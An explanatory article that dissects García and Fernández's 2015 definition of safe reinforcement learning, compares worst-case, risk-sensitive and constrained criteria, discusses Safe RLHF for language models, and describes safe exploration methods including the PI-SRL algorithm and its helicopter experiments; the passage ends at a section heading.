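# García and Fernández's 2015 definition of safe reinforcement learning

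## The definition and what each part of it says

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error in settings where an error can do damage, such as breaking a robot or bankrupting a company. The usual definition, from García and Fernández's *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), is a single sentence made up mostly of technical terms, which one example is enough to explain.

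### A helicopter learning to hover

In reinforcement learning a program, called the agent, learns from the results of its actions. In one example, the agent must learn to keep a simulated helicopter hovering in place. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) uses this task, which comes from a 2009 competition, in its experiments. At each step the agent receives the state, a description of the situation, here twelve numbers for things like position and tilt. It responds with an action, here four control settings. The helicopter moves, the wind pushes it, and the agent receives a new state and a reward, a number that is higher the closer the helicopter stays to its target. A flight lasts 6,000 steps unless a crash ends it early. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means improving that rule.

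To compare policies, one adds up the rewards along a flight, with later rewards counting for less. The total is the return:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a penalty that arrives a hundred steps from now counts for about 37% of its face value. Since the wind differs from flight to flight, the same policy earns different returns, and the average over flights is the expected return. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. (García and Fernández are a little loose here. They describe R itself as already "expected", although the formula they print is the sum along one run, and then they take the expectation in a second step.)

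A policy that occasionally crashes can have a higher expected return than a more cautious one. Suppose policy A scores 100 on 99 out of 100 flights and −1,000 on the other, when it crashes, while a more cautious policy B scores 85 every time. A averages 89, so it is the better policy by expected return.

The agent also has to find a good policy, which requires exploration, or sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best. The simplest method, ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy), picks a random action with some small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. With ε at 0.1, a full helicopter flight would contain about 600 random control settings. Random actions are harmless in a board game, but García and Fernández warn that in a helicopter they can cause constant crashes.

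### What the survey was for

García and Fernández, both at Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, submitted the survey in December 2013, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in August 2015 (volume 16, pages 1437–1480). Work on risk in sequential decisions went back to the 1970s, but researchers defined risk differently. Some defined it as the variance of the return, some as the return's worst value, and others as the probability of reaching an error state, meaning a state labelled dangerous or undesirable, such as a crashed helicopter. García and Fernández wrote that the field lacked "an established taxonomy" and offered one as a starting point for newcomers.

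The definition had to cover both families of methods in García and Fernández's taxonomy. The first family changes the agent's objective to include some notion of risk. The second keeps the objective and changes how the agent explores, using outside knowledge, such as a teacher's advice, or a measure of risk.

### Clause by clause

The definition begins by describing safe reinforcement learning as "the process of learning policies". It therefore defines an activity and gives no test for whether a finished policy is safe. García and Fernández do give such a test in their helicopter paper: a policy is safe if, from any state the agent already knows, it leads only to other known states, none of them an error state. But that test relies on one algorithm's memory of past situations, so it would have been useless for sorting dozens of unrelated methods.

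The definition describes policies "that maximize the expectation of the return", which is also the goal of ordinary reinforcement learning. By this clause alone, policy A from the example above is better than policy B.

The next words, "in problems in which it is important", introduce safety by limiting the definition to problems like the helicopter rather than the board game. In such problems it is important "to ensure reasonable system performance and/or respect safety constraints". García and Fernández never define "reasonable". It presumably means that performance should not fall too low, whether on a windy day or while the agent is still learning, because the maximizing clause already covers a high average. A constraint is a limit that a policy must respect, stated separately from the quantity being maximized.

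The "and/or" in this clause makes reasonable performance enough by itself, so a trading program that avoids heavy losses qualifies even though nobody could get hurt. García and Fernández's helicopter paper had used almost the same words with a plain "and", which joined reasonable performance with the safety of the agent, and it gave collisions and crashes as examples. The survey's wording fits their remark that risk in this literature need not be physical. It fits less well with the survey's conclusion, which describes the techniques as meant for problems in which respecting safety constraints is important and doesn't mention performance.

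The last clause, "during the learning and/or deployment processes", covers both the learning period and deployment, when the learned policy is used for real. A method can perform well in one period and badly in the other. In the 2009 helicopter competition, for example, the ranking counted only performance after learning. When García and Fernández ran the winning method themselves, it earned a high total reward, and all of its crashes happened early in learning. That is a fine result for a simulated helicopter, but the crashes would be expensive with a real one.

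Researchers have since disagreed about whether safety must hold during training. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) allows unsafe behaviour in training but not in deployment, because it assumes that training happens in a simulator, where unsafe behaviour has no consequences. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly is not acceptable. The 2015 definition covers both positions. García and Fernández do give a reason not to rely too heavily on simulators: heavy optimization tends to exploit a simulator's simplifications, so what works there may fail on the actual robot.

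Keeping an agent safe during both learning and deployment is much harder than keeping it safe during only one. Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safety in both periods a longstanding goal that existing approaches struggle to reach. In their method, the agent learns only from previously collected data, then cautiously adjusts a few settings during deployment. They prove that the agent stays safe throughout with high probability.

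### Two choices, four cells

The definition contains two "and/or"s, so it can be laid out as a grid with performance and constraints on one axis and learning and deployment on the other. García and Fernández do not draw this grid. The placements below are an interpretation of how they describe four of the methods they survey.

In Geibel (2006), the agent starts with a reasonably good policy and explores to improve it, but the expected return must not drop below a chosen floor. Heger (1994) has the agent learn the policy whose worst run is as good as possible, which would favour the cautious policy B. García and Fernández count this among the methods aimed more at a safe final policy than at safe exploration. Moldovan and Abbeel (2011, 2012) let the agent explore only with policies that can return it to the initial state with a probability the user sets. A crashed helicopter cannot return,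 so the rule steers the agent away from crashes without anyone having to list them. Abe and colleagues (2010) built a system for collecting tax debts that had to stay within legal, business and resource limits, and the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance put it into use.

| | During learning | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable performance** | Geibel: a floor under the expected return while the agent explores | Heger: the best possible worst run |
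| **Safety constraints** | Moldovan and Abbeel: explore only where return to the start remains likely | Abe and colleagues: legal, business and resource limits on tax collection |

The cells overlap. Geibel's floor is formally a constraint, and it belongs in the top row only because it applies to performance. A method can also fall in more than one cell, since each "and/or" allows either side or both. The tax system's constraints, for example, held at each round of learning and in the finished product. With three options for what to protect and three for when, there are nine ways to satisfy the definition.

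### Where the wording strains

Read literally, the definition requires that safety be important in the problem, but not that the learned policy or the learning process be safe. An ε-greedy agent that repeatedly crashes helicopters would meet it, because the agent is learning to maximize expected return in a problem where avoiding crashes is important. García and Fernández obviously did not mean to include such an agent. They say elsewhere that, in the exploration family, they focus on methods that reduce or prevent undesirable situations in risky tasks. Including that condition in the definition would have fixed this.

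The definition also leaves harm undefined. García and Fernández are again more exact in the helicopter paper, where they describe an error state as one that ends the run with damage or injury to the agent, the learning system or something outside it. In the survey, what counts as harm depends on the method being discussed, and their comparison of methods lists about a dozen notions of risk, from variance to a human observer's feeling that things are going wrong.

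The clause about expected return is a more serious problem, because the first family of methods in the survey replaces that goal with other criteria. García and Fernández write that expected return is not always the most suitable criterion for dangerous tasks. Heger's criterion, the clearest case, ranks policies only by their worst run, and in the example above it selects B, the policy with the lower expected return. Read literally, the definition excludes Heger's method, even though the survey uses it as a leading example.

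In the first family, only the constrained methods avoid this problem, because they maximize expected return among the policies that satisfy some constraint. García and Fernández remark that these methods might belong in the second family, since the objective stays the same, but keep them in the first because adding constraints changes the objective enough. The phrase "maximize the expectation of the return" was probably meant to describe reinforcement learning in general, with the safety part added on. It is still a flaw, because a reader who has only the definition would get the scope of the field wrong.

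García and Fernández acknowledge that their definition also covers methods that nobody designed for safety. They include such methods because of what the methods do in risky tasks. For example, the competition winner, by Martín H. and de Lope, was designed to score highly. It started from neural networks that copied error-free controllers and allowed only slight changes to them. A crash carried a huge negative reward, so raising the score also meant fewer crashes.

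This breadth is mostly good for a survey. It let García and Fernández compare tax collection, portfolio choice and helicopter control using the same questions, and the resulting classification scheme has lasted better than the definition. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still sort safety methods by whether they modify the objective or the exploration. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safe reinforcement learning "inherently a broad concept" and borrow the 2015 list of objectives, but restrict their own survey to constraints.

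The definition is so broad that two groups can both claim to do safe reinforcement learning and share no standard for comparing their results. García and Fernández concede something similar when they observe that most approaches have different safety objectives and produce different safe policies, which makes them hard to compare on a common benchmark. Later authors have often preferred a narrower definition. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) define the goal as maximizing cumulative reward while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment. This wording drops both uses of "and/or", so neither reasonable performance alone nor safety in only one of the two periods is enough. It also makes satisfying the constraints part of the goal, which rules out the crashing ε-greedy agent. A drawback is that it excludes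 Heger's method, which has no constraints, on two counts.

### A restatement from 2024

In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) make the definition longer. They find the idea of safety fairly clear but the term "safe RL" "heavily overloaded", and they sort its uses under four headings: consistent performance, keeping to safety constraints, having an objective that matches the true one, and accepting human intervention. They use these headings to label a series of published definitions. They call the 2015 definition the most generic and give it the first two labels, one for each side of its first "and/or".

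"Consistent performance" is a stronger reading than the original wording needs. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez take it to mean that the agent always performs well across varying conditions, which they note is close to robust reinforcement learning, the study of agents that can cope with uncertainty about their environment. A policy could perform reasonably and still fall well short of that standard. Their four headings also don't distinguish safety during learning from safety afterwards, as the definition's second "and/or" does.

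Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez repeat the 2015 sentence word for word in their own definition and add a second, which requires that the system have the right objectives and a mechanism for humans to intervene. García and Fernández describe a class of problems, whereas the added sentence sets conditions that a system can fail to meet. The new definition has the same difficulty as the original, because it keeps expected return as the thing to maximize, but a few pages later Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list optimizing for the worst case as one of the two standard criteria for safe and robust agents.

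## Safety as a change in what the agent maximizes

The first family in García and Fernández's taxonomy covers goals that can replace expected return, including optimizing for the worst case. They call ordinary reinforcement learning risk-neutral because an agent that maximizes E[R] ignores how widely returns spread around their average. The two helicopter policies from earlier can test the alternatives. Policy A scores 100, except on the 1% of flights that crash, where it scores −1,000, and policy B always scores 85.

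### The worst case

The worst-case criterion, or minimax, which favours B, can be written as:

maximize over policies: min R, taken over all runs that can occur under the policy

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, gave learning algorithms for this criterion, and García and Fernández reproduce a small example of Heger's with three states and two policies, π and μ. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, the figures are:

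| Policy | Expected return | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| π | 311 + 2γ = 312.8 | 44 + 2γ = 45.8 |
| μ | 310 + 2γ = 311.8 | 310 + 2γ = 311.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected return picks π because its expected return is one point higher, while a minimax agent picks μ because its worst-case return is 266 points higher. Most people would probably choose μ here too, since it raises the worst case so much and lowers the average by only one point. But a minimax agent ignores the average. It would still pick μ if π averaged a million and kept its worst case of 45.8, however unlikely that worst case was.

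Heger's learning algorithm has the same severity built in. It is a version of Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, the new estimate is

min( Q(s, a), r + γ max Q(s′, a′) )

with the maximum taken over the next actions a′. The estimate can fall but never rise, so one freak gust counts against an action for good. Gaskett tried the algorithm in 2003 on a simulated cliff edge and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, call the worst-case criterion typically too restrictive. Heger also proposed a softer version that ignores bad outcomes rarer than some chosen probability. Set that probability at 2% and A's crash drops out of the comparison, so A wins. Set it at 0.5% and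 B wins again.

Another form of the criterion guards against a mistaken model of the environment. An agent often has to estimate, from limited data, how likely each action is to lead to each state. Its designer can supply a set P of models that all fit the data, and the agent then maximizes its expected return under the least favourable one:

maximize over policies: min E[R], taken over the models in P

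This form still averages over chance outcomes within each model. If A crashes with probability q, its expected return is 100 − 1,100q, so A ranks below B only if P contains a model with q above about 1.4%. This form seems more sensible for a helicopter, though the result then depends heavily on how the designer chooses P.

### Exponential utility and its sign

Risk-sensitive criteria keep the average and adjust it for risk, with a parameter β that sets how much risk matters. The best-studied one passes the return through an exponential function:

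maximize (1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

García and Fernández contradict themselves about the sign of β. Under their Definition 5, the objective is risk-averse when β is positive, but just after Equation 7, on the same page, they write that it is risk-averse when β is negative.

A short calculation settles which is right for this formula. For small β, e^(βR) is roughly 1 + βR + β²R²/2, so its average is roughly 1 + βE[R] + β²E[R²]/2. Since log(1 + x) is roughly x − x²/2, keeping terms up to β² gives

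log E[e^(βR)] ≈ βE[R] + (β²/2)(E[R²] − E[R]²)

The last bracket is the variance of the return. Dividing by β leaves Equation 7:

E[R] + (β/2) Var(R)

Variance is never negative, so it lowers the score only when β is below zero. For the helicopter policies, A scores about 80 when β is −0.001, below B's 85, and about 93 when β is +0.001, above B. Equation 7 therefore has the right sign, and Definition 5 has the wrong one for this formula.

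The slip probably comes from work that minimizes costs, where the sign reverses. García and Fernández describe one such analysis, by Patek, as risk-averse with positive β, which is correct for costs. Definition 5 also fits their next criterion, which subtracts β times a risk. Researchers still haven't agreed on a convention. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (2026) uses the survey's formula with negative β for caution. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts a minus sign in front of β, so positive β means caution, and notes the lack of consensus.

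### When variance misses the danger

The other risk-sensitive form is a weighted sum:

maximize E[R] − βω

Here ω can be any measure of risk. The traditional choice is variance, which penalizes returns above the expected value as heavily as those below it and can understate rare disasters. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) made the more basic objection that a policy can have a small variance and still be very dangerous.

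Their first example is a six-by-six grid. Eleven squares along the left and bottom edges are error states, and two others are goals, one close to the error states and one in the far corner. The agent earns 1 for entering a goal and 0 for anything else. Each move has a 21% chance of not going as intended. Entering an error state ends the episode, so the agent loses its chance of a reward but receives no other penalty.

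Minimax cannot rank the policies on this grid. Under any policy, enough unlucky slips can leave the agent with nothing, so every policy has the same worst case, 0. Variance alone can make a riskier policy look safer. A policy that heads straight for the nearest error state gets 0 on almost every run, so its returns hardly vary. Suppose it reaches a goal by accident 2% of the time, and ignore discounting. Its variance is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02, and its risk of ending in an error state is 98%. A policy that reaches a goal 90% of the time has a higher variance, 0.09, but a risk of only 10%.

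This is less damaging than it sounds, because the reckless policy also has a very low average. It would score highest in the weighted sum only with β above 12.5. The second example is harder to answer. An agent controls the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column, and its reward depends only on how close the outflow stays to 0.8. The tank level must also stay within limits, and any level outside them is an error state. An agent that always chooses 0.8 gets the best possible return on every run, so its average and worst case are perfect and its variance is zero, regardless of the tank level. When Geibel and Wysotzki ran Mihatsch and Neuneier's risk-sensitive algorithm on this task, changing its risk setting made no real difference.

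Geibel and Wysotzki therefore define risk as the probability of entering an error state and keep it separate from the return. They add a second signal, a cost that is 1 when the agent enters an error state and 0 otherwise. The expected sum of these costs over a run equals this probability. García and Fernández point out the drawback that the agent has to visit error states repeatedly before it can estimate the probability, which for a helicopter would mean crashing many times.

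The survey lists this method under weighted sums, a category that describes the algorithm better than the problem it solves. Geibel and Wysotzki wanted to maximize expected return while keeping the risk below a limit chosen by the user, and they adjusted the weight only to find such a policy. On the grid they set the limit at 13%. The policy with the highest return averaged 0.46 but exceeded the limit in two squares where the safest policy, which averaged 0.442, did not. Their algorithm found a policy in between that stayed within the limit in both squares.

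### Constraints

A problem of this kind comes under the survey's constrained criterion:

maximize E[R] subject to hᵢ ≤ αᵢ for every i

Each hᵢ is something to keep low, such as the variance of the return, and αᵢ is its threshold. The standard mathematical model of a reinforcement learning task, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. With a set of constraints added it becomes a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. (The survey also has a short section on other criteria, mostly from finance, such as value-at-risk, the loss that an investment should exceed only with some small probability.)

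Although expected return is still the objective here, García and Fernández keep constraints in this family, and the usual way of solving such problems supports that choice better than their own brief argument does. Suppose crashes must stay below or at 1 flight in 200. Policy A breaks the limit and B respects it, but tossing a coin before each flight to choose between them does better than B, with a crash rate of exactly 1 in 200 and an average of 87. To find such solutions, one can charge the agent a price λ for each crash, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximize

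E[R] − λ × (crash probability − 0.005)

A scores higher when the weight on risk is below 400, and B scores higher when it is above. At 400 they tie, which makes the coin toss optimal. The constrained problem has become one of maximizing return minus weighted risk, so in that sense the agent has a new objective. The user sets the limit on risk, though, and the algorithm finds the weight.

García and Fernández criticize constraints for three reasons. The threshold is hard to choose and can easily be too permissive or too restrictive. Constraints also do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term. Finally, constrained methods tie risk to the return or its variance, which is unsuitable for most dangerous tasks.

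The complaint about return holds up least well today. It already fit the survey's tax-collection system poorly, because that system's limits were legal and practical, and a separate cost signal removes the problem. The threshold is still hard to set. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) assumes that the designer may know neither the right cost function nor the right limit, and that both must therefore be inferred. Whether a constraint can prevent an early disaster depends on how the designer writes it.

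### How constraints became the usual meaning

In their 2024 survey, Wachi and colleagues call the constrained criterion a prevalent approach to safe reinforcement learning and sort it into seven formulations. Here cₜ is the cost at step t, ξ is the limit, and a probability of 1 means the limit holds on essentially every run.

| What stays under the limit | Formula |
|---|---|
| Average total cost | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ ξ |
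| Average discounted count of visits to unsafe states | E[Σ γᵗ · (1 if unsafe at t, else 0)] ≤ ξ |
| Chance of ever entering an unsafe state | P(unsafe at some t) ≤ ξ |
| Average cost at each step | E[cₜ] ≤ ξₜ for every t |
| Total cost on every run | P(Σ γᵗcₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 |
| Cost at each step of every run | P(cₜ ≤ ξ) = 1 for every t |
| The same, with a limit that changes over time | P(cₜ ≤ ξₜ) = 1 for every t |

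The main distinction is between limits on the average cost and limits on the cost of every run. If 99 flights have a cost of 0 and the hundredth has a cost of 50, the average is 0.5, which satisfies an average limit of 1, but the hundredth flight far exceeds the same limit applied to every run. The stricter limit on every run usually reduces the agent's reward.

Some of the formulations reduce to others. A limit on the total cost of a run becomes a limit on each step if the agent tracks how much cost it can still incur and never exceeds that amount. The chance of entering an unsafe state is at most the average number of visits to unsafe states, so keeping the undiscounted average below 0.01 keeps the chance below 1%.

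Limiting the average total cost is among the most popular choices, largely because cost then has the same mathematical form as reward and a Lagrange multiplier is easy to apply. But it does little to address García and Fernández's concern about disasters early in training. Wachi and colleagues list 17 works that use this formulation with an agent learning by live interaction, and only one of them guarantees safety during training. Methods that offer such guarantees usually set limits on every step.

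Benchmarks and software, including OpenAI's Safety Gym of 2019, encouraged the same narrowing, and recent papers often treat constraints as the definition of safe reinforcement learning. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the field "can be naturally formalized" as a CMDP. *SGPC* (2026) describes safe reinforcement learning as finding the best policy within a safe set, with expected reward, expected cost and a cost limit. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) both cite the 2015 survey alongside standard work on CMDPs, though the second paper's own method is risk-sensitive. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) give a somewhat wider account, which begins with constraints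 and costs but mentions variance and the probability of catastrophic failure as alternatives.

The narrower meaning of "safe reinforcement learning" is practical because two research groups can both measure a cost and compare it with a limit. But work on exponential utility now tends to be called risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, so a newcomer could easily miss that the 2015 survey counted it as part of the same field.

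### The same criterion for language models

Developers also use constraints to train chatbots. They commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

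In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated this as a constrained problem. The language model is the policy, the prompt is the state and the whole answer can count as one action. Paid workers first marked each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

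The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels trained a separate cost model, which scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Dai and colleagues wanted to maximize average reward with a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. They judged that too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

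maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] + d ≤ 0

The parameter d sets how strict the limit is. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, the weight on the harm penalty. λ rises when the average harm score is over the limit and falls when it is under.

Switching to an average matters more in Safe RLHF than in the textbook CMDP. Wachi and colleagues assume that costs are never negative, so a safe step can't cancel out a dangerous one. Safe RLHF allows negative costs, so safe answers can offset a harmful one. With d at zero, nine answers that cost −1 and one that costs +8 average −0.1, which satisfies the constraint despite the one very harmful answer.

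Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, an open model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of answers that workers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model more helpful. They compared the first round with seven fixed weights on the harm penalty, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the adjustable weight. The result is now mainly of historical interest, and it covers only single-turn conversations with one small model, on a test set that the same team assembled.

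The formulation has had more lasting influence than the model. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the standard constrained RLHF objective, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that handle images as well as text. Other work addresses its weaknesses. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for requiring three trained models, which takes a lot of memory and computation, and solves the constrained problem more directly from the preference data. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes replacing Safe RLHF's continually adjusted multiplier with a fixed penalty.

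Researchers have also criticized the use of average cost. A 2025 method called HC-RLHF requires the safety limit to hold with high confidence, and *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, which makes it harder for many mild answers to offset a terrible one.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged. They use a small set of prompts to find one value of λ. Raising λ never raises the expected cost, so a simple search finds the value at which that cost just meets its limit. The system then draws several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. This method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the others they tested that involve no retraining, and it came close to methods that retrain the model.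 It still limits only the average cost, and Chittepu and colleagues warn that λ may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the ones used to set it.

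## Safety while the agent is still learning

Most of the objectives described so far concern the policy that training ends with. The 2015 definition allows a method to address only that policy's safety, because its last clause reads "during the learning and/or deployment processes". García and Fernández observe that most methods that change the objective aim for a safe final policy, and that how the agent explores then matters little for safety. Constrained methods are an exception when they keep exploration itself within the constraints. Evaluating whether learning is safe means counting crashes from the first flight, when the agent knows least, instead of only after training ends.

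In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) train robots in simulation and permit unsafe behaviour there. The simulated robots must reach goals without breaking safety constraints, on four tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. They break constraints more often early in training than late. Over the last tenth of training, the violation rate averaged between 0.30% and 4.91%, depending on the task, which was the lowest of eight methods on three tasks and nearly the lowest on the fourth.

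García and Fernández (2019), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add to the survey's warning about simulators by noting that sometimes none is available, and that when a policy trained in one falls short on the real machine, the agent has to keep learning there safely. They also argue that reinforcement learning generally has no testing phase, because the agent never stops learning. That seems too strong, since the 2009 helicopter competition had a testing phase, but it is fair for a robot that must keep learning while deployed.

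### Why the agent needs outside knowledge

García and Fernández argue that an agent cannot completely avoid danger in a high-risk environment without some outside knowledge. If it learns only by trial and error, it has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

Suppose a helicopter agent must choose between two untried actions, left and right, one of which causes a crash. The agent's experience so far would be the same whichever action causes the crash, so its probability of choosing left is the same in both cases. In at least one case, it therefore has at least a 50% chance of crashing. A bigger penalty for crashing does not help, because the agent receives the penalty only when it crashes.

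An uninformed agent may avoid crashing because it is lucky or its environment is forgiving, but nobody can promise in advance that it will be safe. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no one can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about how the environment behaves.

To escape the argument, the agent needs knowledge that shows whether left or right is safe before it tries either. A list of dangerous actions is enough, as is a list of error states combined with a reasonably accurate model of the helicopter. The list of error states alone is not enough, because the agent may know that a crash is bad without knowing which action leads to one. The agent can also copy a teacher who always acts safely, even if it never learns why the teacher chose left. To safely try anything the teacher has not done, it needs a further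 assumption, such as that small changes to an action have small effects.

Using warning signs to avoid danger also requires prior knowledge. If the reward drops steadily as the helicopter tilts, the agent could back off before it crashes, but it has to know beforehand that danger arrives gradually.

### Four ways to guide exploration

The methods in García and Fernández's second family differ mainly in where their knowledge comes from and when the agent gets it. The simplest starts the agent with informed estimates of how good each state or action is. Maire (2005) and Song and colleagues (2012) found that this drastically reduced collisions with obstacles in small grid worlds. However, exploration soon takes the agent to states that the initial knowledge does not cover.

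In another method, the agent learns from recorded demonstrations. Abbeel and colleagues (2010) recorded a teacher flying a helicopter, used the recordings to build a model of how the helicopter moves, and computed a policy from the model before testing it on the real machine. The agent does its trial and error safely inside the model. However, the policy depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations, which do not show what to do in a situation the teacher never encountered.

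A teacher can also give advice during learning. In Clouse's 1997 method, the agent asks for help when its estimates for all the available actions are nearly equal, which Clouse took as a sign of uncertainty. In a maze, though, the true values are nearly equal almost everywhere, so similar estimates are weak evidence of uncertainty. Most methods of this kind also judge danger from the current state, and by then it may be too late for the teacher to help.

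Alternatively, the teacher decides when to step in. In a system by Vidal and colleagues (2013), a person watches a robot, presses a joystick button to punish a mistake, and then steers the robot to a better position. The person must watch constantly, and García and Fernández point out that the same person may intervene in one situation and ignore a very similar one.

The last method, risk-directed exploration, uses a measure of risk that the agent learns for itself. Gehring and Precup (2013) have the agent choose the action with the highest

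Q(s, a) + wC(s, a)

Here Q is the usual estimate of return, w is a weight, and C converges to the negative of the average size of the agent's prediction errors for that action. The agent therefore favours actions whose results it can predict. The method worked for helicopter hovering, but the argument above applies to it in full, because C is unreliable until the agent has experience and so gives the least protection at the start.

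### How PI-SRL works

García and Fernández's own algorithm, Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning (PI-SRL), is one of the methods in which the learner requests advice. They published it in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2012, in the paper with the helicopter experiments. It needs a teacher that is safe but need not be very good, such as a simple hand-written controller.

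In the first stage, the agent copies the teacher. It starts with an empty store of cases. Each case consists of a state, the action to take there and an estimate of the return that follows. At every step, the agent measures the distance from the current state to the nearest stored state. If the distance is within a threshold θ, the state counts as known and the agent repeats the stored action. Otherwise, the teacher acts and the agent stores what the teacher did as a new case. When the store is full, the agent deletes the cases it has used least.

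When García and Fernández simply recorded 100 helicopter flights by the teacher, they got 600,000 cases and a policy that crashed continually. With this selective storage, the policy needed fewer than 50,000 cases and flew without crashing.

In the second stage the agent tries to improve on the teacher. A state counts as known if the nearest stored state is within a distance θ, which is 0.3 for the helicopter. If the nearest stored state is 0.2 away, the agent takes the stored action with a small random change, drawn from a bell curve whose width σ the user sets. If the nearest stored state is 0.5 away, the teacher acts until the helicopter is back in a known state.

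After each flight, the agent updates its store only if the flight's total reward came within 5% of the best so far, or beat it. It replaces an old action with a changed one if the result was better than expected, and it adds the new states in which the teacher had to act. The known region can therefore grow or move.

PI-SRL treats unfamiliar states as dangerous, so the agent doesn't need to visit error states first. This can misjudge the risk either way, because a new state may be harmless and a single gust may cause a crash from a familiar one. García and Fernández assume that nearby states call for similar actions and that similar actions have similar effects. They set θ to the average distance between one state and the next when the teacher is in control, so a state counts as known if it is within roughly one step of a state the agent remembers.

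### What the tests found

García and Fernández tested PI-SRL on four simulated tasks. They compared it with the method that won the 2009 helicopter competition and with Geibel and Wysotzki's risk-sensitive method, and based both methods' starting points on the same kind of safe behaviour. The totals are averages over ten runs.

| Task | Numbers in a state / an action | What counts as failure | Episodes | θ | σ with the highest reward |
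|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car parking | 3 / 1 | Hitting a wall or obstacle | 500 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Pole balancing | 4 / 1 | Pole tilts over 12° or cart leaves the track | 12,000 | 0.02 | 0.00009 |
| Helicopter hovering | 12 / 4 | Crashing | 5,000 | 0.3 | 0.009 |
| Business management | 12 / 10 | Bankruptcy | 100 | 100 | 90 |

In car parking, the agent at its best setting found a shorter route on the other side of an obstacle and raised the average reward per attempt from the teacher's 4.75 to about 6.1. It also had 78.8 collisions in 500 attempts, or nearly one in six. With σ at 0.0009, it had no collisions but parked only slightly better than the teacher.

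In pole balancing, PI-SRL at its best setting earned more reward than the competition winner and failed less often. Failures also became rarer, with 126 in the first 4,000 episodes and 117 in the remaining 8,000. The reward was higher near the centre of the track, so the agent also moved away from danger as it improved. In car parking, however, the better route ran closer to the obstacle.

The helicopter results are the most encouraging. The teacher's average score was about −78,000 per flight. With σ at 0.0009, PI-SRL averaged about −36,000 over 5,000 flights without a crash. Raising σ to 0.009 improved the average to about −15,000 but led to some crashes. The competition winner averaged slightly better, about −14,000, but crashed much more often.

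In the business task, the agent ran a company against five hand-coded rivals, deciding things like prices and advertising. PI-SRL earned the highest total reward of the three methods and had few bankruptcies, and a more cautious setting had none.

PI-SRL reduces failures, and on the helicopter task it improved a lot without any. But the user has to find the right σ. García and Fernández advise starting near zero and raising σ until the policy is good or the damage is high, which could mean crashing a real helicopter to find the limit.

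The safety of the copied policy also depends on conditions staying the same. When García and Fernández tripled the random disturbance to the car's steering, a policy that had been free of collisions hit the wall continually, even with σ at zero. The teacher's quality also affects how well and how safely the agent learns. With a teacher that occasionally crashed the helicopter, the agent still learned to fly nearly optimally, though it crashed more while learning. With a teacher that crashed on nearly every flight, the agent improved somewhat and then stopped improving.

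### From a sharp threshold to a gradual one

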